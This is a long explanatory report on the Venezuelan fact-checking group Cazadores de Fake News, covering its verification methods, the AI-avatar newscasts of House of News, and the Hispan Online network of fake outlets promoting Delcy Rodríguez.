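# Cazadores de Fake News and its investigations of fake news presenters in Venezuela

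## What Cazadores de Fake News is and how it chooses its cases

Cazadores de Fake News ("fake news hunters") is a Venezuelan organisation that checks rumours and investigates covert propaganda on social networks. It began in 2019 as a circle of friends who forwarded news to one another. It became known abroad in February 2023, when it showed that the English-speaking presenters of a supposed news channel, House of News, were AI avatars, computer-generated video figures that speak whatever text a user types in. Venezuelan state television had broadcast the videos. In 2026 the group exposed a larger set of fake outlets, Hispan Online. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026), the outlets' propaganda ran on 30 YouTube channels with more than 47.5 million views.

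Cazadores de Fake News, a small community, spotted the avatars while a national broadcaster was airing them. Unlike a state, the group cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. It works mainly from publicly available online material and links to it, so readers who distrust the group can repeat its checks.

### From a WhatsApp group to a registered organisation

The friends came together during the long power cuts of 2019, when internet access was poor and reliable news was scarce. In its *Manual Cazadores* (2023), Cazadores de Fake News describes WhatsApp groups in which members shared articles from independent outlets and from journalists they trusted. Readers soon began asking about other items they had received, and the friends moved this work to a forum on Telegram. In *Los Cazadores*, an early page about itself, the group described the forum as a supplement to its news-sharing network.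 Any member could raise a doubtful item, and the others would analyse it together. At that time the group issued two kinds of finding, a "fake news alert" for something wholly false and a "clarification" for something misleading, partial or disputed.

By August 2022 the forum had about 950 members. Adrián González, the engineer who directs the organisation, called the forum the heart of the group at a public event that Diario de Los Andes covered in *Adrián González para hacer frente a la desinformación es necesario crear redes*. The community had registered as a non-governmental organisation in Santiago, Chile, on 16 December 2021, according to *How we verify information*, the methodology Cazadores de Fake News updated in February 2026. Cazadores de Fake News lists journalists, educators, lawyers, engineers and human rights activists among its members.

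Members of Cazadores de Fake News do not sign their articles. In *Privacy and protection*, the group says this is because journalists and activists are persecuted in Venezuela. Without names, readers cannot look up who did the work and have to judge it by the evidence alone.

Rumours spread easily in Venezuela partly because people have few other sources of information. In February 2023, González and the heads of two other monitoring groups blamed the crisis of the traditional media for allowing false news to spread, as Diario La Región reported in *Foro de Medianálisis develó patrones desinformativos en Venezuela* (2023). For much of the population, social networks are one of the only ways to get information, according to Global Voices' *How the Maduro government pays to promote propaganda and disinformation in Venezuela* (2024). These networks are also restricted. X, formerly Twitter, was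 still blocked for millions of Venezuelans in November 2025, as Cazadores de Fake News noted in *How Maduro's government spreads covert propaganda on X* (2025), and Monitoreamos describes people turning to TikTok for news as a result. On Instagram, false copyright complaints have become another way to censor the press, which the monitoring group VE Sin Filtro denounced in Runrun.es' *VE Sin Filtro alerta otra forma de censurar la prensa en redes* (2026).

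The same conditions make checking harder, because there may be no public office or trusted outlet that has already established the facts. During one wave of rumours about child abductions, the authorities had confirmed nothing. Cazadores de Fake News could still trace a gruesome photograph of a supposed victim to Nicaragua, according to its *I am a venezuelan «Tuitera de la Patria»*, but that did not show whether any child had been abducted.

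### The terms the group works with

Cazadores de Fake News has reservations about the term "fake news". It points out that the European Union and the United Nations advise against the term as too vague, and that politicians have used it against outlets whose coverage they dislike. Its handbook instead classifies content by whether it is true and the intent behind it.

Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning harm. The group's example is a photograph of a man who had supposedly lost his memory in a robbery and was in a Venezuelan hospital. People who wanted to help had shared the same picture for years in Honduras, Nicaragua, Peru and Mexico. Disinformation is false or misleading content created to do harm. The group's example is a document that the government politician Jorge Rodríguez presented as proof that the opposition leader Juan Guaidó had appointed someone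 to a post. The group found serious inconsistencies in the document's logo, signature, job title and date, and concluded that it was forged to damage an opponent. Another category covers true information released to hurt someone, such as a leak just before an election.

Intent is the hardest part of this scheme to establish. An image search can show that a photograph is old but not why somebody posted it, and the flaws in the Guaidó document are much better evidence that it was forged than of who forged it. The group therefore also examines the sender and the channel for clues about purpose. These clues don't prove intent, and readers are less able to check a finding the more it depends on motive.

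An influence operation is a planned and deceptive effort to change what a chosen audience thinks. The handbook breaks it into three parts:

- Strategy: the plan, however minimal, such as pushing a hashtag, coordinating accounts or flooding a conversation with repetitive posts.
- Message: the content, which may be false, may be propaganda or rumour, and may also be true.
- Assets: whoever or whatever carries the message, from party activists, journalists and influencers to fake accounts.

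Fact-checking alone will miss some operations because their messages can be true. In those cases, an investigator may have to show that the assets are fake or that they act together.

One such asset is the fake newscast (*falso noticiero*), a channel, site or account that looks like a news outlet but exists to spread covert propaganda. Some copy real reports and slip their own material in among them, along with memes and viral videos. Some will also publish anything for a fee. The group thinks the worst outcome is when a genuine outlet repeats the material in good faith, because the operators can then cite that outlet and leave out where the story began.

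The group traces all this through open-source investigation, which uses only publicly accessible material, such as search engines, reverse image searches, maps, old usernames and public Telegram channels. WhatsApp, where the community started, is much less accessible to these methods. The last and usually most difficult step is attribution, which means finding out who made, ran, paid for or ordered an operation. These are four separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't answer the others.

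### Which cases the group takes up

Before an investigation begins, an editor assesses the case's reach, public relevance and verifiability. Cazadores de Fake News considers a case to have reach if it has gone viral on at least two social platforms, if someone has sent it to the group's chatbot and it is also circulating on another network, or if radio, the press or television has carried it. A little-watched video can therefore qualify once a television channel picks it up. The group sets no minimum number of views for a post to count as viral, so much depends on the editor's judgement.

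Cazadores de Fake News considers a claim relevant if it matters to Venezuela or Venezuelans. It gives priority to health, elections, discrimination, natural disasters, influence operations, and attacks on journalists and human rights defenders. A claim is verifiable if reliable sources and tangible data exist that could confirm or refute it. The group therefore doesn't check opinions or predictions, although it may point out a falsehood on which an opinion rests.

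Cazadores de Fake News is inconsistent about how many of these tests a case has to pass. The requirement is "at least one" in its methodology but "all three" in its answers to frequently asked questions. An obscure lie about an election would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The stricter rule is probably closer to how it handles ordinary hoaxes, since the methodology separately excludes opinions and anything "not viral or relevant" from debunking. The looser rule suits investigations of networks better, because a cluster of new fake accounts can be worth exposing before any of its posts has spread widely.

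Cazadores de Fake News avoids debunking obscure hoaxes because a correction repeats the claim. When the organisation correcting it has a large following, the correction may show the hoax to more people than would otherwise have seen it and make the people behind it look important. The handbook similarly advises journalists and activists attacked online to record every incident in a table, but to reply only after considering whether the rumour could cause harm, endanger a particular group or keep people from exercising their rights, and whether a reply would amplify something few people have seen.

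This is sensible, but the people whom a hoax reaches first get no correction, and many of them will have made up their minds by the time it has spread across two platforms. The delay may be longest for rumours in private WhatsApp groups, where the checkers cannot watch the spread and depend on somebody sending them a copy.

Once a case is open, a fact-checker looks for the origin of the material and writes a draft, and an editor confirms each argument before publication. The article must link to at least two pieces of primary evidence. The group normally uses human sources only for background. When open sources are not enough and the case is important enough, it accepts testimony supported by at least two reliable, independent sources. It does not use anonymous sources as proof against a hoax.

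### Verdicts and corrections

The group now uses four labels. "False" covers fabricated claims, forged documents, impersonation and digitally altered pictures. "Misleading" covers real material taken out of context. "Context", called "What We Know" until February 2026, covers cases where the facts are incomplete or accounts conflict. "True" is for the occasional genuine item that people doubt.

The definition of "False" also includes entirely synthetic content, which confuses how something was made with whether it is true. An artificial presenter can read out a correct figure. The group's yellow stamp handles this better. It covers at least a fifth of any image or video the group reproduces from fake accounts, propaganda or AI generation, and identifies the kind of material without judging whether its statements are true.

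The July 2024 version of *Methodology of Cazadores* contains Cazadores de Fake News' fullest statement on how it handles errors. When the group corrects an article, it promises to add a dated note at the top explaining the change. It deletes social media posts that contain errors and publishes new ones, and it fixes spelling without notice. In the same document, the group reasons that most people who pass on a hoax are its victims, so it hides their identity unless they have spread disinformation more than five times in a year, are public figures or news outlets, or have more than 5,000 followers.

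### From single hoaxes to networks

One good piece of counter-evidence is enough to show that a photograph is false, but the group's current methodology requires at least five common patterns before it will say that accounts belong to one operation. That is a demanding standard if the patterns are independent, but less so if they overlap, as a shared creation date and a shared lack of followers easily might. The patterns also show only that the accounts belong together, not who runs them. Three early cases, all older than this version of the methodology, differed greatly in how far they got towards identifying the operators.

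In March 2021 a crowd of Twitter users began defending the FAES, a special unit of Venezuela's national police. They attacked the news site El Pitazo over a report on the death of an alleged FAES officer, and three days later they attacked the human rights organisation Provea, which had attributed 672 killings in 2020 to the unit. Cazadores de Fake News downloaded 34,995 tweets for *The trolls who defended FAES on Twitter* and isolated 85 accounts. Sixty-five of them were created in February 2021, 36 on a single day. Several came in pairs with almost the same username, created minutes apart, and many followed one another. This is strong evidence of coordination, and Twitter had suspended all 85 by the end of March. The group could not say conclusively who was behind them. One account had written as though its owner were a serving officer, which is a lead but not proof, since anyone could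 have written that.

The campaign for Alex Saab was far larger. Saab, a Colombian businessman close to Nicolás Maduro's government, was fighting extradition from Cape Verde to the United States on money-laundering charges. Cazadores de Fake News' *Logbook of pro-Alex Saab's cyber information operation* (2021) covers more than a year of findings, including accounts that looked automated, hired influencers in Nigeria and Ghana and, as early as March 2021, AI-generated profile photographs of people who did not exist. In October 2021 the group described 22 fake news sites that had defamed Roberto Deniz and Alek Boyd, who investigated Saab's business. Its later summary, *#DefamedJournalists*, gives the number as 21. One of the sites posed as a fact-checker and copied articles from Cazadores de Fake News.

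The sites in this case were traced to a company, Arroba Percepción, which denied controlling them and said it had only hosted them. All of them went offline within hours. According to Cazadores de Fake News, the company's management took them down and said it had acted as an intermediary in creating them. A hosting provider can also take sites down, so the shutdown doesn't show whether the company controlled them, or who ordered or paid for the articles. The tactic was still in use in August 2026, when journalists and news outlets told the group that their posts about another businessman, Betancourt, were drawing waves of hostile replies while fake outlets published flattering stories about him, as Caracas Chronicles described in *The Digital Operation Defending a Venezuelan Oligarch* (2026).

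The state's role in the *Tuiteros de la Patria* ("tweeters of the homeland") was public. Each morning the communications ministry posted a hashtag of the day. Large numbers of people who had linked their Twitter accounts to the Patria System, the government's platform for social benefits, received digital bonuses for repeating it. Cazadores de Fake News' *10 questions about the Tuiteros de La Patria* dates the network to 2018 and explains that Twitter kept suspending its members because the platform forbids payment for pushing trends, whatever the politics of the hashtag. The group counted at least 2,000 suspensions in 2021 and thought the real figure was closer to 3,000.

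Many Venezuelans had assumed that these accounts were automated bots. Cazadores de Fake News interviewed one of the tweeters, a 39-year-old single mother it called Patricia, who ran more than 15 accounts by hand. She earned 80 dollars from them in a good month, when the monthly minimum wage was below seven dollars. She did not support Maduro, and she supposed the payments were a way to count who had not yet emigrated. She had also believed the abduction photograph from Nicaragua.

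In December 2021, Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* attributed one set of accounts to Venezuela and named Cazadores de Fake News as one of three research partners with whom the company had shared data, alongside the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Venezuelan set held 277 accounts and 860,060 tweets, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* (2021). It included 18 bot-like accounts from the Saab campaign, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Why Twitter Suspended 277 Chavista Accounts* (2021). In *Maduro's Menagerie*, the Stanford Internet Observatory saw four or five distinct groups and could not verify that the accounts had a direct link to paid tweeting, although the Venezuelan ones behaved as earlier reports on the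 practice had described. The evidence for the payments therefore comes instead from the ministry's daily hashtags, public announcements of the bonuses, the app that counted the tweets, and people like Patricia who collected the money.

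## How the House of News presenters were shown to be AI-generated

House of News Español, the channel whose presenters Cazadores de Fake News exposed, appeared on YouTube and other platforms in February 2023. Its videos looked like items from an American news programme, with an English-speaking presenter and Spanish subtitles. VICE found five of them on YouTube, all posted within a month.

In one video, a blond man asked "how true is it that Venezuela is such a poor country?" and suggested that the media had exaggerated. He said that hotels were busy for Carnival and that Venezuelans were spending money on the Caribbean beaches. About half of the nearly two-minute video was footage of a mobile phone on which somebody described holiday packages in Spanish. In another, a Black presenter discussed income from the Caribbean Series, a professional baseball tournament that Caracas had just hosted.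 He cited 10 million dollars from tickets and 7 million from food, according to El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023). A third video linked the opposition's former interim government to the mismanagement of 152 million dollars. Its presenter concluded that Venezuelans did not really feel there was any opposition, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023), a reprint from the Financial Times.

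Press reports call the three presenters Noah, Daren and Emma. The channel's creators paid YouTube to show the Carnival video as an advertisement, which considerably widened its audience. In early 2023, VICE found that this video had 270,000 views and the one about the opposition had more than 100,000. Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) gives a figure of nearly 716,000 views by 3 March, probably a total for the channel. These numbers are hard to interpret because some people who saw the advertisement may only have been waiting for another video to start.

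Minor pro-government personalities then shared the videos on Twitter and TikTok as favorable foreign coverage. Hosts on the state channel VTV played them on air directly from the tweets. González told VICE that this let them avoid responsibility for the content. One host, Barry Cartaya, claimed that people in the United States and much of Latin America were discussing the baseball figures. No official figures existed, according to *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), an article by the news agency AFP in the Buenos Aires Times.

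Cazadores de Fake News responded on Twitter by quoting the on-air disclaimer that neither VTV nor the host was making the claims, and added that the speaker was an AI-generated avatar, not a news outlet. AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Video Featured Fictitious News Anchors Discussing Venezuela's Economy* preserves the tweet and dates the incident to 15 February 2023.

### From a face to a catalogue

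In its handbook, Cazadores de Fake News recommends identifying an unknown speaker in a video by taking screenshots at distinctive moments and running a reverse image search on each. InVID, a free browser extension, extracts the frames automatically. Reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture, while face-search engines such as PimEyes look for the same face in other pictures, so they can connect a newsreader with the same person in an advertisement or on a company's website.

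Synthesia, a London company that sells AI video, offered the faces of Noah and Daren as avatars. El País described a catalogue of more than a hundred avatars, including a chef, a woman in a hijab and Santa Claus. AFP counted 93 and found both presenters among them. Cazadores de Fake News also identifies Synthesia in the handbook, but doesn't explain there how it traced the faces to the company. The handbook links to the group's own report on the case, *Artificial sí, inteligentes no tanto* ("Artificial yes, intelligent not so much"). Investigators had a recent precedent in Wolf News, a pro-China outlet that the research firm Graphika had just exposed. Its presenters, Alex and Jason, came from the same catalogue.

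A match of this kind is close to proof, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But Synthesia models its avatars on real actors, so the presenter could in principle be the actor, hired to read the news in an ordinary studio. To rule that out, a checker can compare details that would change in a new recording, such as the clothes, framing and gestures. In this case, Synthesia told VICE that it had identified the user and banned them from its service, which it would hardly have done if the videos had been made without its software.

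The scripts' claim about baseball income is best described as unsupported, since there was no official figure to compare it with. Cazadores de Fake News could, however, prove deception about the source, because viewers thought the AI-generated presenter was a foreign journalist.

### How typed text becomes a newsreader

Synthesia films actors, who consent and are paid, and uses the recordings to build what it calls "digital twins". A customer picks one from the catalogue, types a script and chooses a language and a voice. The software turns the text into synthetic speech and generates a video in which the actor's mouth moves to match. The process could take as little as ten minutes, and a subscription cost about $30 a month when VICE reported on it. House of News therefore did not need a studio or anyone who spoke English well.

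Misbar cited the presenters' peculiar grammar and lagging speech as signs that they were artificial, but only the lag comes from the software. The customer writes every word the presenters say, so the grammar comes from whoever wrote the script. Odd choices such as "paradisiacal" for a beach suggest that the writer was thinking in Spanish.

González thought the broken English mattered little because the videos were meant for Venezuelans, most of whom would not notice it. The Spanish subtitles, headlines and channel description support this. María Virginia Marín, who heads ProBox, a group that tracks disinformation on Venezuelan social networks, told the Financial Times that the videos were partly aimed at an international audience. But her explanation of why they might be persuasive better fits viewers in Venezuela. In her account, someone who sees what looks like a foreign reporter describing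 a prosperity they have never experienced may start to wonder whether it exists and they are just not part of it.

The actors have no say in the script either. Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had appeared in the film *Prometheus*, worried about this before his avatar was made. He took the contract to his agent, his union and lawyers, and Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his likeness for anything illegal or unsavoury, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?* Two years later he received a clip of his avatar as a newsreader, praising the state of Venezuela.

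Dewhirst's story is credible, but the reports of it are imprecise. Far Out dates the contract to 2021, while International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* dates it to 2022. Far Out also calls the clip a fake CNN report, though House of News did not claim to be CNN. The script it describes, with its claim that the media had exaggerated the country's financial troubles, closely resembles that of the Carnival video. Dewhirst was probably one of the faces of House of News, but neither article names the avatar, so it is not certain which one. Other models made similar discoveries. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* describes a Guardian investigation in which several people who had posed for Synthesia learned that groups linked to authoritarian states had used their likenesses.

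### The four visible signs

Most viewers will never search a catalogue. For them, Cazadores de Fake News listed four signs of an AI-generated presenter in its handbook of September 2023. Each has an innocent explanation as well:

- The head and face move around a fixed axis, with little variety of expression. People reading from a prompter also tend to hold still.
- The lips and the voice do not match. Dubbing or a faulty upload can have the same effect.
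- Hair, earrings or shirt lapels move unnaturally. Heavy video compression can distort small details too.
- The speech is halting or monotonous, or lacks a local accent. A missing local accent means little when the presenter is supposed to be foreign, as in House of News.

At least one of the signs was present in this case. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) noted that the avatar's speech was slightly out of sync with its mouth. That was a good reason to look further, but on its own it would have been weak evidence that the man was artificial. Several signs together are only somewhat better evidence, because one bad recording can produce more than one of them.

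The list also reflects the software of 2023. Even then, the handbook warned that AI-generated faces were becoming harder to detect. It advised readers to check whether the eyes were in the same position across a set of suspicious profile pictures, a flaw typical of the generators then common in fake accounts. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes how cheap or free tools have since let users make images and video from a written description. These tools work differently, and there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

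Some AI videos still contain visible errors. In January 2026, after the United States attacked Venezuela and captured Maduro, PolitiFact debunked clips in which a girl vanished from the background, a flag disappeared after a man waved it, and Venezuelan flags had the wrong number of stars or stars of the wrong shape. None of these errors is on the 2023 list. The clips did not show newsreaders, so they don't test the list directly, but they suggest that a checker who relies on a fixed list will miss some errors. PolitiFact also traced the earliest copy it could find to a TikTok account that had posted other AI-generated videos, a clue that doesn't depend on picture quality.

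Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, described AI content that month as perfectly credible in appearance "at least without careful analysis", in a broadcast carried by WYSO (2026). This is an expert's impression, with no error rate, but it is consistent with treating the four signs, such as lips that lag behind the words, as reasons to look more closely at a presenter and not treating their absence as proof that the presenter is real. A presenter with no visible flaw may be a better avatar or a real person, and real people can also front fake newscasts, as Hispan Online's hired actors did in 2026.

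A match in Synthesia's public catalogue is strong evidence that a presenter is AI-generated, but the check can miss some avatars. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) pointed out that Synthesia's customers could also upload their own. These would not appear in any public catalogue, so the lack of a match is almost no evidence that a presenter is real.

### Removal, new rules and a joke from Maduro

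When VICE first asked Synthesia about the videos, the company did not confirm whether they broke its rules. Shortly after the article appeared, Synthesia announced that it had banned the customer. It later told the Financial Times that it had done so as soon as an employee discovered the video on Twitter. Both accounts can be true if the employee found the video at about the time VICE was asking.

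The company also reported the channel's content to YouTube, which removed it. In March, YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared pro-government misinformation, including House of News. State television had already broadcast the material by then, and its viewers may not have heard about the suspension.

Synthesia told the Financial Times that it had banned all content in the style of a news report, introduced a digital watermark to mark videos as AI-generated and tightened its review of each video. The ban is probably the most useful of these measures, because moderators can easily see that a customer is imitating a newscast, even when they lack the context to judge the script. After an earlier case in Burkina Faso, chief executive Victor Riparbelli had explained that the scripts contained no explicit language and that moderators needed to understand the context. A script about baseball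 tickets also contains no explicit language, and a moderator in London is unlikely to know what the Caribbean Series earned.

On 10 October 2024 Synthesia restricted political content to customers with an enterprise account and a custom avatar. This protects actors like Dewhirst, since political customers can no longer use stock avatars. However, outside investigators can't identify a political video made within the rules by matching its presenter to the stock catalogue, which was their best test, so they depend more on the company to know who its customers are.

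Maduro mocked the affair in February 2023. "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," he said, then announced that he was a robot and imitated one. A few weeks later he introduced an AI presenter called Sira on his own programme, *Con Maduro+*, and the propaganda site Venezuela News followed with two more, Venezia and Simón. Sira is poor evidence about House of News. Independent groups in Venezuela have also made AI presenters, and Maduro openly presented Sira as artificial, while House of News hid what its presenters were and who was behind them.

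### Who was behind the channel

Several outlets claimed more than the evidence shows. PetaPixel ran the headline *Venezuelan Government is Using Deepfaked Presenters to Spread Disinformation* (2023), El País wrote of a "state-sponsored" campaign, and International Business Times reported that the government was using Dewhirst's avatar. "Using" is fair if it means that a state channel broadcast the videos, but nobody has shown that the government made, paid for or ordered them.

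Cazadores de Fake News was more careful in its own statements. Its journalist Héctor Mazarri described to El País an organised attempt to push narratives favourable to the government, which concerns whom the content served. González told VICE that the theory was that there was an organised strategy, but that he could not directly attribute the videos to Maduro's government. He added that such operations are designed to leave no link that would allow attribution. That may well be right, but the lack of a link is not evidence of government involvement, because a private supporter acting alone would leave none either. The AI Incident Database lists the party that deployed the avatars as unknown.

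The private intelligence company Nisos made the most detailed attempt to identify who ran the channel. Its report of 4 May 2023, *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network*, named a Venezuelan marketing specialist and video blogger as the likely creator and operator. The report ranked its clues from strongest to weakest, and they differ greatly in strength.

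The script is the best evidence. The specialist published a video about the income from the baseball tournament, and several days later House of News uploaded one with the same wording, the same sales figures and similar footage. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain the match, especially as there were no official figures for both to copy. But House of News could have taken the text from his public video, or a client could have given both the same script. The match therefore connects him or his source to the text, but does not show that he controlled the channel.

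The location is much weaker evidence. The transparency information on one of the channel's social media pages showed that its operator was in Venezuela, where the specialist claims to live. This undercuts the channel's pretence of being a foreign news outlet, but it hardly narrows the search for a person, since millions of people live in Venezuela. Nisos also noted that in February 2023 the specialist had spoken favourably about using AI to create characters for a series about dinosaurs, but many people in marketing were talking about AI that month.

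A logo he had reportedly made for an estate agent in the United States shared features with the House of News logo, including letters formed from empty space and a mixture of thin and thick strokes. Designers commonly use these techniques, so the resemblance adds little to this case, though it might support one that was already strong.

The clues, mainly the script, make him a reasonable suspect, but nothing Nisos published proves that he ran the channel. Nisos qualified its assessment with "likely" and added a disclaimer that its assessments should not necessarily be taken as fact. He is a private individual, and Nisos included no reply from him.

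The evidence linking him to the government is even more indirect. As of 2019, his listed employer had at least three contracts with a state mining corporation. He and the head of another marketing firm, a former director of social media at the communications ministry, followed each other online, and both companies had used "Digital VE" in their names. But people in the same trade often follow one another, "VE" is a common abbreviation for Venezuela, and contracts with a mining corporation from four years earlier do not show who commissioned these videos. Nisos stated that it had not directly tied the channel to the government, and the government denied any relationship with the channel.

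Who made the videos is only partly known. Somebody used Synthesia's software, and the specialist may have written the script or shared its source. Who ran the channel remains a matter of probability, and who paid and who gave the order are unknown. Synthesia had a customer account and YouTube had sold the advertising, so their records might identify who paid. However, Synthesia did not name its customer when it announced the ban, and the name on an invoice could belong to an agency working for somebody else.

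## How the Hispan Online network was traced

The presenters whom Cazadores de Fake News investigated in March 2026 were real people, unlike the House of News avatars. They hosted YouTube newscasts that favoured Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's acting president after the capture of Maduro. Each channel looked like an outlet from a particular country or region, with a name such as Colombia Actual, México en Datos or El Informe Europeo. A Venezuelan who saw several of them might think that journalists across Latin America had independently come to approve of the new government.

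LatAm Journalism Review's *Coordinated YouTube campaign aims to legitimize image of Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez* reports a first count of 14 channels with more than 50 videos and 32 million views. Cazadores de Fake News named the whole operation Hispan Online, after its most productive channel.

### Real actors in fake newscasts

Caracas Chronicles reported that an intermediary agency had hired more than 20 actors living in Argentina to play the presenters. They were citizens of Argentina, Colombia and Chile, and several had worked in voice-over and dubbing, so they could imitate the accent of the country a newscast supposedly came from. *La campagna di disinformazione russa contro Milei* (Pistilli, 2026) gives the number as 15, which is probably an earlier count.

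The finding rests on identifying individual people, which doesn't quite rule out AI, because a face search could also lead to the actor behind an avatar. There is stronger evidence that the actors were filmed for this work. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported that a company had recruited actors through a casting process and recorded the videos at its offices in Buenos Aires. One of the presenters also confirmed that the footage was of her.

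She was Camila Arena, who describes herself as a journalist and actress. In a statement from Buenos Aires dated 25 March, Arena (2026) said that a company had hired her as a freelancer, mainly for institutional videos with no political content. For what she understood to be a programme pilot, it gave her fragmented phrases and asked her to use different accents. She said somebody then edited and manipulated the material without her consent, so that she seemed to be a journalist for international media spreading false news in favour of the Venezuelan regime. She had signed no contract or authorisation for this use, and she was particularly concerned about Venezuelan friends who knew her views.

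Arena has an obvious reason to distance herself from the videos, but her account is plausible. Actors often record lines out of order, and a few harmless sentences about oil or growth would not reveal where they would appear. She doesn't explain how the fragments became complete news items. Ordinary cutting might have been enough, or somebody might have altered her words with software. The original recordings would settle this. Her account also covers only her own work, so it does not show what the other actors knew.

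This case shows the risk of assuming that every suspicious presenter is AI-generated. If the group had announced that these presenters were avatars, the operators could have refuted it by producing an actor, and viewers might then have concluded that the newscasts were genuine. The wrong label would also have directed the investigation towards a software company and one of its customers, rather than towards an agency, a casting call, a studio and colleagues who might be willing to talk.

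### From one advertiser to 30 websites

The group started with the advertising because the channels contained little information. Most had hardly more than a logo, and many of the videos were unlisted, so they didn't appear in YouTube's search and people normally reached them through a link or an advertisement.

Google's Ads Transparency Center lets anyone look up an advertiser and see its advertisements. F. G. Medios S.A., an advertising agency in Buenos Aires, had paid for the Hispan Online videos. By monitoring the agency's entries there, the group found 30 channels, which had published at least 90 videos and received more than 47.5 million views.

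Some channel descriptions included a web address formed from the channel's name. The group expected the other channels to have sites too, searched for them by hand and found 30. Each site linked to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube accounts of the same name. There were 30 YouTube channels, 32 Instagram accounts and 29 Facebook pages.

The group then compared when and how somebody had set up the sites. The domain records, which are the public entries for web addresses, put all the known registration dates between 17 and 25 February 2026, with 14 on 20 February alone. The YouTube channels appeared between 18 February and early March. The clues vary a great deal in strength:

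| Clue | What it shows alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| F. G. Medios paid for the videos' advertising | The channels had a common advertising buyer | Whose money it was, since agencies buy for clients |
| The sites and channels have the same names | Somebody wanted each pair to look like one outlet | Whether one operator ran all the pairs |
| All known registrations fall within nine days | A coordinated launch is likely | Who coordinated it |
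| All sites use WordPress, Cloudflare and the Jetpack plugin | Very little, because these are common tools | Almost everything |
| All sites use one Argentine domain provider and one theme developer | Somewhat more, as the sites claim to be from many countries | Whether the provider simply had many customers |
| Every site has the users "administrador", "periodista 1" and "periodista 2" | Somebody probably copied one template | Whether the builder also ran the sites |
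| At least five sites embed videos of the same presenters | Those sites belong with the channels | The status of the other 25 |

The matching names are weaker confirmation than the registration dates and user names, because the group found the sites by searching for the channels' names. It did not use the dates or user names, such as "periodista 2", to find them. If the 30 sites had been independent outlets with similar names, their registrations would have been scattered over years.

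Together, the clues make it practically certain that one person or firm built all the sites. They are weaker evidence that one person or group ran them, because a web design firm can build 30 sites from one template and hand them over to 30 clients. The content is better evidence of a single operator, since unrelated clients would have no reason to publish versions of the same articles with the same pictures.

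### Sorting 11,391 articles

The sites had published too much for the group to read, so it used generative AI to help build a tool that downloaded the full text and images of every article. The tool collected 11,391 articles from a single month. It then compared the images and found hundreds of clusters in which several sites had used exactly the same featured picture.

Images work well for this because the operators changed nearly everything else. They gave each version a new headline, reworded the text and sometimes translated it into Portuguese, so a search for matching sentences could miss the copies. But real newspapers also share agency photographs, so somebody still has to read the articles in a cluster and compare them. The use of AI to build the tool matters little, because anyone could open those articles and see whether they told the same story.

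One cluster was about joint ventures between PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and American oil companies. On 16 and 17 March, a Dominican, a Mexican and a Brazilian site published versions of the story with the same figures, 250,000 barrels a day and 22% of national output. The Dominican version added the price of fuel in the Caribbean, the Mexican version added the Dos Bocas refinery and the energy ministry, and the Brazilian version added the presidential palace and opportunities for Brazilian investors.

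Besides the shared figures, the articles had the same sections in the same order, similar stock transitions such as "in this context", and the same picture. Three newsrooms would be unlikely to have all of this in common by accident. The figures alone would prove little, because honest newspapers also repeat agency figures and add a local angle.

Venezuela was the subject of 1,912 articles, about 17% of the total. Brazil came second with about 14%, while Colombia, Mexico and Argentina each accounted for between 8% and 9%. The sites averaged about 64 articles each on Venezuela, or roughly two a day. Many of these articles praised Delcy Rodríguez and her brother Jorge, the president of parliament, or reported favourably on the oil sector, the economy and new laws on amnesty and hydrocarbons. The 1,912 figure includes all articles about Venezuela, not only propaganda.

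More than four-fifths of the articles were about other countries. Caracas Chronicles left open whether they were camouflage for the Venezuelan material or part of separate campaigns on the same infrastructure. Camouflage is the simpler explanation, since a supposed Mexican news site that wrote only about Caracas would look odd. But the sites could also have carried a campaign for another client, and no one could rule this out without checking the articles on Brazilian or Colombian politics for a consistent slant.

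### Did a machine write the articles?

The sites averaged about 380 articles each in the month, or nearly 13 a day. That is unremarkable for one newsroom, but together the 30 sites published about 380 articles a day. The group argued that a small team of human writers could not have produced so many, adapted by country and language. It was the first time the group had documented signs of automation or generative AI sustaining an operation of this size aimed at Venezuelans.

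The argument depends on the word "small". If a writer needs 15 minutes to adapt an existing story and add a picture, that makes 32 stories in an eight-hour day, so about a dozen people working every day of the month could have produced them all. This would be expensive and tedious, but the operation had the means to hire more than 20 actors and buy tens of millions of views. The three user names don't show that only three people were at work, since several people can share a login.

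A simple program that copies agency reports and swaps words for synonyms could also have produced the articles. That would explain their volume, but not the choice of the Dos Bocas refinery. A person or software had to pick a refinery that would interest Mexican readers, and language models are good at this kind of adaptation.

The Brazilian version contained "empresas americana", without the plural ending on the adjective, and left the Spanish word "barriles" untranslated. The group took these mistakes as signs of automatic translation, but a Spanish speaker writing Portuguese in a hurry could also make both, and a current language model rarely would.

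Automation is the best explanation, mainly because of the volume of articles and their repeated structure. People probably chose the stories and a language model rewrote them, but a larger human team using translation software could also have produced them. Publication times could help distinguish the two. Articles published at even intervals through the night would suggest automation, although WordPress also lets a person schedule posts in advance.

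### The trail to QSocial

Most domains in the network used a privacy service to hide their owners' details, but at least five did not. Three of these listed the registrant as "QSN Big Data", with a Gmail address that contained the same name, as Caracas Chronicles reported. Two Dominican domains listed "QSocial". Both were registered in the same second on 20 February, almost certainly in a single order.

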